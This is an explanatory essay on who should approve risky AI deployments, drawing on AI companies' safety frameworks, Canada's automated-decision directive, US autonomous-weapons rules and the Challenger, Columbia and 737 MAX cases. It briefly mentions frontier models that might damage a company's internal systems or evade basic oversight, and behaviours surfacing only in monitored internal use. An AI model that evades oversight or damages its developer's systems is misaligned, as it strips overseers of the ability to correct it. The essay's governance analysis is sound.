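# Who should approve risky AI deployments: technical staff, executives, boards, independent bodies or elected officials

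## What approving an AI deployment means

An AI system is deployed when it goes into use, whether by the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. Approval is the decision that a deployment may go ahead. For ordinary software, a product team makes this decision routinely. The developers of the most capable models treat it differently because they think such a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. They have written rules, usually called safety frameworks, for assessing these dangers before a model is deployed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose first version dates from September 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published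 one by then. A framework can describe the tests in great detail without specifying who has the authority to approve a deployment.

### One release, from tests to launch

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model named Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partner organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work only. Its system card, the developer's account of the model's tests, dangers and safeguards, describes how the company reached this decision.

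Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it could damage the company's internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review, a check on whether the model behaves as its makers intend, before opening it to widespread use by its own staff. The model passed, and staff got access on 24 February. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment chapter, a team from three departments ran about a dozen assessments in parallel during that window but missed the most concerning behaviours, which surfaced only later, in monitored internal use.

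Further testing showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Because of this, Anthropic decided to give the model only to partners who would use it for defence.

Anthropic's specialists ran the in-house tests, and outside groups, including government organisations, ran others. The specialists wrote up their findings and took comments from colleagues. The file then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who implements the safety framework and, with the chief executive, approves deployments. The officer made the "ultimate determination" of how the model changed the company's published estimate of catastrophic risk. Anthropic still judged that risk to be low. The public learned all this afterwards from the card.

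The framework did not require Anthropic to hold the model back from general sale, according to a footnote in the card. Someone at the company chose to, but Anthropic wrote only "we decided". The model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, which left the assessors with noisy trends and impressions from internal users, a source Anthropic itself described as subjective and not necessarily reliable. Staff had also found oversights late in the process that could have led them to underestimate the model. Anyone who approves a release on this kind of evidence is relying heavily on the people who compiled it.

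An approver signs off on a model together with its users and safeguards, so the answer isn't always a plain yes or no. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) describes two products that share one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces). Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The model, its users and its safeguards can also change after approval. Two days after launch, Anthropic changed how one of Fable's new safeguards worked.

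### Five powers

People say loosely that a committee "signs off" a model when it may be doing any of five different things.

Advising means giving an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group that studies test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company's leadership decide without the group, and states that the group cannot "filibuster". Approving means deciding that the deployment goes ahead. OpenAI gives this power to its chief executive or a delegate. A veto is a narrower power that lets its holder block a deployment but not order one.

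Reviewing afterwards means examining a decision someone else has already made. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, did this when he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. He called the company's first reply "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs he had requested. Such a review can embarrass a company and may change its next decision, but it comes too late to affect the one under review. Stopping means withdrawing or restricting a system that is already running.

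One body can hold several of these powers. OpenAI's board, for instance, can both review leadership's decisions and reverse them. Problems arise when the written rules don't say who holds which power, which Stelling and colleagues found to be common. Most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The study's scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a company with a vague document could still be clear in practice about who decides, but outsiders can't tell.

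### Five possible holders

The argument for letting technical staff decide is that the people who built or tested a system know the most about it. But they may know much less about the company's legal position or who will suffer if something goes wrong.

Executives are responsible for the whole organisation, so they can weigh a danger against the company's other obligations. They also control the money for further safeguards. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for both the launch decision and the resources. A delay also hurts executives most directly.

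A board of directors is somewhat independent of management, since its members did not build the product or promise customers a launch date.

An independent body, such as a regulator, an auditor or a standards organisation, is supposed to gain nothing from a launch. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, argues in its policy that the best way to carry out its safety recommendations is probably to have third parties judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation.

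Elected officials have a public mandate. If a deployment exposes millions of people to a risk they never agreed to, an official whom those people can vote out has a claim, which no company officer has, to accept or refuse that risk.

These claims describe what each approver brings in principle. A board that gets all its information from the chief executive, for example, has little independence in practice.

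### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Control moves down this chain because the people lower down have better information.

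In their model, a superior and a subordinate must pick one project, or none, from several that look identical at first. For a deployment, the superior might be a chief executive, the subordinate the team that built the model, and the projects different ways of releasing it. Both can work to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. At least one project is bad enough that neither would pick one without knowing what it is worth.

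If the superior learns the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate suggested. If she learns nothing and he has learned something, he proposes *his* favourite. She cannot tell whether it is also hers. But their interests overlap to some degree, so his proposal is worth on average a fraction α of her best outcome *B*, which is better than doing nothing and better than guessing. She accepts. Her expected result, before the cost of her own effort, is therefore

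*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α*B*.

In the second term, she holds the formal authority and he holds the real authority. Accepting is her best move given what she knows, so she is not being lazy.

The subordinate's effort to gather information matters only when the superior is uninformed, because an informed superior doesn't need what he finds. The superior is uninformed with probability 1 − *E*, so the more she investigates and overrules him, the less reason he has to gather information.

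Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Let her best project be worth 100. Let there be an 80% chance that the subordinate's favourite is the same project, and let it otherwise be worth nothing to her. Suppose his costs are such that he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. Suppose reaching probability *E* costs her *kE*²/2, where a higher *k* means a busier superior. She investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, which happens where 100(1 − 0.8*e*) = *kE*. The two conditions together give:

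| Superior's cost of effort (*k*) | She learns the facts (*E*) | He learns the facts (*e*) | She accepts his proposal uninformed | Her result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (has time) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 55.0 |
| 180 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 64% | 67.6 |
| 280 (very busy) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81% | 73.4 |

In the first row, her result is 50 from her own knowledge plus 20 from his proposals (0.5 × 0.5 × 80), minus 15 for her effort. The busiest superior gets the best result, even though she has the least control. Aghion and Tirole show more generally that when a superior chooses how many subordinates to oversee, the best number always leaves her somewhat overloaded, because overload makes her promise not to interfere believable.

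The example's case for an approver who is too busy to read the file assumes that she loses nothing from a wrong acceptance, so it doesn't carry over to dangerous AI systems. If she instead suffers a loss *L* in the other 20% of cases, accepting blindly is worth 80 − 0.2*L*. That is negative when *L* exceeds 400, and an uninformed superior should then refuse. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one of the projects would hurt her, and the subordinate can give her evidence she can verify, she can also withhold her acceptance until he has ruled that project out. An approver who could never have run the tests can therefore still insist on proof, but only if she can check it. The Mythos Preview file shows that such evidence is getting scarcer as models outgrow their tests.

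Oversight discourages subordinates only when they are searching for something neither side yet knows. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking improves behaviour when both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement. Approving a model involves both situations. Checking that staff ran every test they promised is ordinary monitoring, while the search for dangers nobody has listed depends on their initiative.

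Two more results are relevant to deployments. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's will withhold information that would help her investigate, because she would overrule him more often if she were better informed. The power to stop a project is also weaker than the power to refuse it at the start. If reversing a project under way causes a loss, the superior will reverse it only when the mistake would cause a greater one, and will let smaller mistakes continue.

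### Judging an approver

The first question about any approver is what they know and who told them. Summaries can hide disagreement between experts. In the tests behind Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts rated the model's help with weapons as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero on a scale of four. An approver who sees only one conclusion drawn from such ratings is relying on the judgement of whoever drew it. Approvers may also lack relevant facts altogether. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, using Anthropic's own figures, that the filters against biological weapons did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when roughly 50,000 people had access. If the people approving models in those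 months believed that the filters covered all traffic, they misunderstood what they were approving.

An approver is independent to the extent that they can refuse a deployment without suffering for it. The members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, and the leadership they advise appoints and reappoints them. This gives members a reason to hold back objections, though it doesn't prove that they do. Structural protection for independence is rare across the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed a score of zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

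The time an approver has for review is easy to overlook because organisation charts don't show it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior investigates less before accepting a product when its commercial life is short, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she does not check at all. They add that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Fable 5's system card is more than 300 pages long.

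An approver also needs the power to refuse a deployment, and the refusal must stand even when more senior people want to go ahead. An adviser whom the leadership can bypass lacks this power.

Last, someone identifiable has to answer for the result. So far, the law mainly penalizes the company. California's SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Courts elsewhere have tried to follow real authority more closely. Aghion and Tirole report that legal specialists in the 1990s increasingly held that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, presumably because they then have time to find out what is happening.

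## Which deployments need approval, and how senior the approver must be

A large organisation may deploy dozens of AI systems in a year. If its most senior people had to approve every one, they would have no time to examine any of them properly. Many institutions therefore sort deployments by risk, so that the most senior people only have to approve dangerous systems and a harmless system needs only its manager's agreement.

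The approver's seniority matters most when a mistake would hurt many people or be hard to undo, because a senior approver has the standing to accept a risk on behalf of people outside the team that wants the system.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government sorts its automated decision systems by points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. These are decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they receive a benefit. The directive doesn't cover systems still in a test environment.

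The department that wants the system fills in a questionnaire when design begins and again before launch. The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The system's data can add up to 55 points, and its effects on people up to 52. The other 62 points come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the kind of decision.

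Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask about safeguards, such as whether the department consulted anyone and whether people can appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, it takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a share of 169 points, determines the system's level.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Approver, 2023 text | Approver, 2024 proposal |
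|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Deputy head | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the civil servant who runs a department, and an assistant deputy minister is one rank below. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers, so both texts require ministers to approve a Level IV system before it can operate.

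The 2023 text required no approval for systems at Level I or II. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring approval from the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program that uses the system. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger "senior-level accountability" among the improvements. Departments must now also approve the questionnaire's results whenever they update them.

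Requirements for human involvement and outside review also rise with the level. At Levels I and II a system may decide a case without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Level I systems need no outside review, but the department must consult at least one qualified expert at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV.

It is harder to establish how often a system is rated high enough to need approval from a deputy head or ministers. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 published assessments by August 2024. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary inquiry (*CIMM*, 2023). Neither total shows how many systems were rated Level III or IV, the levels that require this senior approval.

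Individual assessments show that some systems at the lower levels needed no approval under the older rules. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system give it 30 points and Level I, with "None" listed for approval. In another assessment that the Government of Canada published, the discount for safeguards cut the score from 54 to 46. That system was rated Level II and also needed no approval.

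### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Defense Department bases its approval requirement on the type of system. Its Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator once activated. These weapons generally need senior approval before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

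Three people must approve development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. All four rank close to the secretary of defense.

The early approval is useful because an institution that has already spent years and billions on a weapon will find it hard to refuse approval. Canada's process has a weaker early check. A department completes its first questionnaire at the design stage, but the approval in the table is for operating the system, which the department has already built or bought by then.

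Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. So are certain defensive systems under human supervision, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

A rule that requires approval for a type of weapon is harder to manipulate than one based on a risk score, because a developer can't avoid it by answering a few questions optimistically. But the rule depends on how the type is defined, and a contractor that wants to avoid the review has a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous. The review can also be waived exactly when the pressure to field a weapon quickly is greatest.

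### How high approval goes in AI companies

AI companies have no common scale like Canada's, so outsiders have to compare the frameworks each company has written. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks using 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

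OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on board oversight. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The study concluded that chief executives mostly keep wide discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge from their boards.

| Company | Arrangement in the framework | Board oversight | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | The board or its risk management committee makes the final decision | 90% | 18% |
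| OpenAI | Leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision | 90% | 35% |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board receives their reports | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | Four managers, including the general counsel, form a governance board | 10% or less | 38% |
| Amazon | Testers report a crossed threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and lawyers | 10% or less | 21% |
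| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | 10% or less | 12% |

Naver's row shows why the approver's rank is a poor measure by itself. Its board makes the final decision, but the company scored only 10% for reporting risks to senior management and the board. Directors who aren't regularly informed about risks have little more than formal authority.

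The companies did far better on setting out how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Most of them, then, have written down some steps for the decision but leave it to management.

The scores are partly out of date because Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company whose board committee never refuses anything could still score well.

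### Google DeepMind

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines two tiers of dangerous capability. A model at the "tracked" level could contribute to significant harm, and one at the "critical" level could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping people with modest resources carry out a biological attack.

Google first assesses what the model could do without safeguards. If the model reaches neither tier, the company deems the risk acceptable. If it reaches one, staff develop safeguards and write an assessment of the risk that remains. If it reaches a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Google can then release the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk.

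Google doesn't identify this function. The section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", and describes responsibilities as clearly defined across all levels of the organisation, but it names no committee or office-holder. The two tiers differ only in the evidence that staff must supply. The same unnamed function appears in both, so a reader can't tell whether a model that could contribute to a catastrophe goes to anyone more senior.

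Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months earlier, is more specific. It identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Products that use the models go through separate reviews. The report also describes an AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, its parent company. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as a human across most tasks.)

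The council brings directors into discussions of AI risk and gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term questions, but it doesn't approve releases. The forum does, and it is the highest approver at Google that outsiders can identify. It may well be senior and strict, but Google hasn't said in either document who sits on it or whether a director can overrule it.

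### What the law requires companies to write down

Two sets of rules now push companies to be clearer. One is the EU's AI Act, under which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, requires the framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for severe risks. Someone has to oversee how the company handles these risks, and the code suggests a board committee. Each risk must have an owner, such as the head of research. A senior manager who doesn't run the business that creates the risk, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor the risk owners. Someone such as the head of internal audit has to check that the whole arrangement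 works.

California's SB 53 requires less detail on this point, but it makes large developers publish a framework describing how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry this out. The statute sets no minimum rank for the approver and doesn't list the approver's identity among the required disclosures, so wording as general as Google's may be enough in California. In Europe, a company must assign responsibilities to people or bodies, although it can still choose who gives final approval.

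### Sorting three deployments

Suppose three systems are waiting for approval: a chatbot for office staff, a system that decides who is eligible for a welfare benefit, and a new frontier model that an AI company wants its own researchers to use. Canada's rules can be used to classify the first two, and Google's are a better fit for the frontier model.

The chatbot drafts emails and summarises meetings. It makes no administrative decisions, so Canada's directive doesn't apply, and the manager of the office can approve it once the privacy and security staff have reviewed it. The approval should state what the chatbot is for. If caseworkers start asking it whether an applicant qualifies for help, it is supporting an administrative decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that support such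 decisions, so the deployment would need a new assessment even if the software hadn't changed.

The benefits system can cut off somebody's income. A hypothetical score of 98 out of 169 risk points, or 58%, would put it at Level III. The deputy head would then have to approve the system, and a human would have to make the final decision in each case.

If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for safeguards, just over the 80% mark, its score falls to 98 × 0.85 = 83.3, or 49%, and the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 text, the system then needs no approval and may decide cases without a human. Because the department has described its safeguards well, the deputy head never has to judge whether they work.

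Google avoids this by having its staff decide whether a model goes to review based on what it could do without safeguards. The reviewers then consider the safeguards. Canada could similarly choose the approver based on the score before the discount, which would keep the benefits system at Level III.

The frontier model is the hardest of the three to classify, because nobody outside the company will use it and it may look like an ordinary office tool. Google's rules for internal use depend on the danger. If the model could help with biological weapons, Google lets staff use it without first deciding that the deployment safeguards are adequate, but still requires adequate security for the model's weights. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. If the model could greatly speed up AI research or evade basic oversight, the governance function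 must approve a "high-risk" internal deployment.

The distinction makes sense because a model that evades oversight can do damage without a malicious user. Here the researchers will give the model access to the company's code and computers, so an error could spread through the systems the company would need to fix it. That may be impossible to reverse, so the model belongs at the highest level. Its approver should outrank the research leaders who want to use it. Anthropic carried out a check at this stage, a 24-hour review before staff could use Claude Mythos Preview.

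### Thresholds that nothing reaches

Strict requirements at the top level of a scale protect people only if some systems reach that level. In Canada, a system needs about 128 of the 169 points to reach Level IV, the top level. If the department earns the discount for safeguards, the system needs about 151 points before the discount, or 89% of the maximum, so it would have to score as dangerous on nearly every question.

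Companies set their own thresholds and can change them. Stelling and colleagues describe a case at xAI, which makes the Grok models and had included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI may have decided that they measured the wrong thing, but it gave no clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed them for that reason or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

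A threshold can also move without anyone rewriting it. Meta promised to stop development in certain cases if its safeguards failed, but only where its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise no longer applies once a competitor's model offers the same help. Google also allows its assessors to consider whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. Comparing a model with those already available is a reasonable way to estimate the harm that one more release would add, but if every company does this, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

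Vague wording has a similar effect, because a threshold such as "severe" risk applies only when someone at the company judges the risk to be severe. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

An institution can test its thresholds on a system that has already caused serious harm, using only what people knew before its launch. If the system would have been rated mid-scale, the threshold for the top level is too high. But lowering it sends more cases to the senior approver, who then has less time for each, and lowering it too far would defeat the purpose of sorting cases.

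### Risks scored by the team that wants to launch

In Canada, the assistant deputy minister whose program will use the system is normally responsible for completing the questionnaire. Under the 2024 proposal, the same official would approve the system at Levels I and II. This official knows the program well but probably wants the system, and a lower score means less work and fewer people who can object.

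The Government of Canada makes this worse by instructing departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. Suppose the department that owns the benefits system, which scored 98 points with no discount, doesn't know the answers to five questions that would each have added three points. The score falls to 83, or 49%, and the system moves from Level III to Level II because the department knows less about it.

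Canada has some checks against teams scoring their own systems too low. Departments must publish their results, and officials can ask them for documents that support the answers. The 2024 proposal would also have the outside experts review the questionnaire along with the system, which could catch a score that is too low. But Level I systems get no expert review, so a team that underrates its system enough to place it in Level I avoids the experts most likely to notice.

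AI companies rely on their own staff in much the same way. At Amazon, the testing team reports to senior leadership when it finds that a model has crossed a critical threshold, so leadership may never see a mistaken finding that a model is below it. Outsiders could repeat the tests, but the highest score on this criterion was 50%, for Anthropic, followed by 25% for OpenAI. All twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

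The team should still answer the questionnaire, since nobody else knows the system as well, but an office with no stake in the launch should set the level. That office should count an unknown answer as high risk, which gives the team a reason to find out. It should also rescore a random sample of the systems rated lowest, because no senior approver will see those.

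## Leaving the decision to technical staff

The engineers and researchers who build and test a system usually know it better than anyone above them, and they are often the first to notice problems. If they also decide whether to deploy it, nobody has to summarise the evidence for a senior person who wasn't involved, which would lose much of the detail. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle, describes how a 40-minute briefing on possible damage to the shuttle shrank to a three-minute item by the time it reached the mission's managers.

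Technical staff often already have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, which is effective control over decisions, so giving them formal authority, the right to decide, can seem like a small step.

Leaving the decision to technical staff can fail in two ways. Managers may overrule staff who want to stop a deployment. Or staff may have the authority to decide but approve a deployment they shouldn't, because they depend on the launching team for their pay and promotion. Giving staff a stronger vote helps with the first problem but does little for engineers who are afraid to use the vote they have.

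### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Since 1982, NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters. On the afternoon before the launch, its engineers in Utah heard how cold the night in Florida would be, and by evening they had prepared an argument for waiting. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had blown past the main seal, the worst case so far. Cold makes the rubber hard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using hard rubber to shoving a brick into a crack when you need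 a sponge. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F.

According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said later that evening that he was "appalled" by the recommendation. But he also said he would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that moment Thiokol had a veto in practice.

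Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves to recommend a launch, and one of them read out the recommendation when the call resumed. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

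Thiokol's engineers lost their veto because it belonged to the company, and their managers could decide how to use it. The Commission concluded that management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer, but Mason told investigators that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

Lund's explanation is more useful to anyone designing an approval process. In earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". They couldn't, and nobody else could have either. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals didn't fail even on launch day, so a proof that they all would fail would have been wrong. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had no data to do it with and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".

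The case is a weaker argument for engineers than it sounds, because putting them in charge doesn't guarantee caution. Hardy went over the same data with several of his own advisers, who agreed that it did not rule out a launch. They had a point, since a flight at 75°F had also shown soot past a seal. Thiokol's engineers had themselves accepted flying with eroded seals for some time, and Boisjoly described certain test results as his "comfort basis" for doing so.

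The engineers also disagreed about who should have decided. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had asked beforehand for "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

Boisjoly's position is easier to defend if the right managers hear the engineer, and here they didn't. The two most senior officials in the launch chain, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never learned that Thiokol had objected. Neither did the launch director, Gene Thomas, who testified that they wouldn't have launched if they had known. The NASA managers on the call had treated the matter as one to settle at their own level. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, had also waived a formal launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing.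 Challenger therefore supports giving engineers a veto about as well as it supports making sure that their objection reaches someone who has one.

### What the Columbia board wanted

The Challenger commission asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986, but its head never got direct authority over safety work in the field, where the programmes still funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, criticised this in 1990, but NASA did not change the funding.

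In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers assessing the damage had asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without images that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA had once again reversed the burden of proof.

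Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent, so no manager had to overrule them. The Board attributed this silence partly to the safety staff's reliance on the shuttle programme for money and staff, which it found limited their ability to oversee operations and report problems.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was a technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards. Only this body could waive a standard. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

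Each of those powers closes a gap that Challenger had exposed. Under them, Mulloy could not have granted six waivers to his own project. The definition of an anomaly matters because it affects what gets reported. Aldrich had testified in 1986 that the booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the reports that would have reached him. In an article by the journalist Graham Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

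The Board had considered a simpler idea from a 2002 task force, which wanted an independent safety function to hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch. It thought this imperfect, though it agreed that somebody independent should be able to stop the preparations. Approval given only at the end is a weak check, because by then the programme has spent years deciding what to test and report, and the keyholder sees only the results of those decisions.

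### How NASA built it

NASA set up an independent technical authority before the shuttle flew again. The outside group that checked NASA's reforms said in a statement carried by SpaceRef that it felt the agency had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations. The authority later had three branches, for engineering, safety, and health. According to NASA's *General FAQs*, a disagreement between a technical authority and a project manager goes up both chains of command, one level at a time, and reaches the head of the agency if nobody settles it sooner.

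Who funds and appraises technical staff is as important as their right to object. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, in the engineering branch, the technical authority assigned to a project gets funding from outside the project, and managers in the centre's engineering organisation sign the annual appraisal. The project manager therefore does not judge the performance of the person who tells them a design is unsafe.

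NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) divide the decision in more detail. The manager of the project accepts the risk, and NASA insists that this be one accountable person and not a committee. The technical authority then has to agree with three things:

- that the technical case behind the decision is sound;
- that the manager is senior enough to accept a risk of this kind;
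- that the risk is acceptable.

At NASA, if the technical authority disagrees, the decision moves to the next level of management. If the decision puts the lives of people such as astronauts at risk, their official spokesperson must also consent. If it endangers the general public, the head of NASA consents on the public's behalf.

The 2022 rules are weaker than what the Columbia board asked for. In the board's design, an engineer's refusal to waive a standard was final unless the project changed its plans. The 2022 rules still let a more senior manager accept the risk, but the manager has to do so knowingly. Under them, a technical authority who refused to agree in 1986 would have sent the O-ring question to Aldrich and, if necessary, to Moore, neither of whom ever heard about it.

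Funding has remained a problem. In 2018, fifteen years after the Columbia accident, NASA's Mission Support Council approved a plan to work out the minimum number of independently funded technical authority posts and find the gaps (*Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo*). NASA's announcement of the 2025 report by its outside safety panel lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel's conditions for making it work include adequate resources and assured independence from cost and schedule pressure.

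NASA's culture has been harder to change than its organisation chart. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost several thrusters as it carried its first two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had accepted the risk of thruster trouble without establishing why the thrusters overheated. Investigators interviewed 66 people about how NASA and Boeing had handled the flight. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One described arguing the opposing view as "pushing a rock uphill". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

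The technical authorities may not have failed. NASA eventually brought the capsule home empty and the astronauts waited for another spacecraft, a better outcome than either shuttle crew had. Still, objecting can exhaust even engineers whose salaries are safe, and some will stop doing it.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

In US aviation, many of the people who certify that aircraft are safe are employed by the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises large manufacturers to do much of the certification through their own staff. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees were approving work as FAA representatives when the 737 MAX was under review.

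Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had known of a related danger since 2012, when a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond after the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency.

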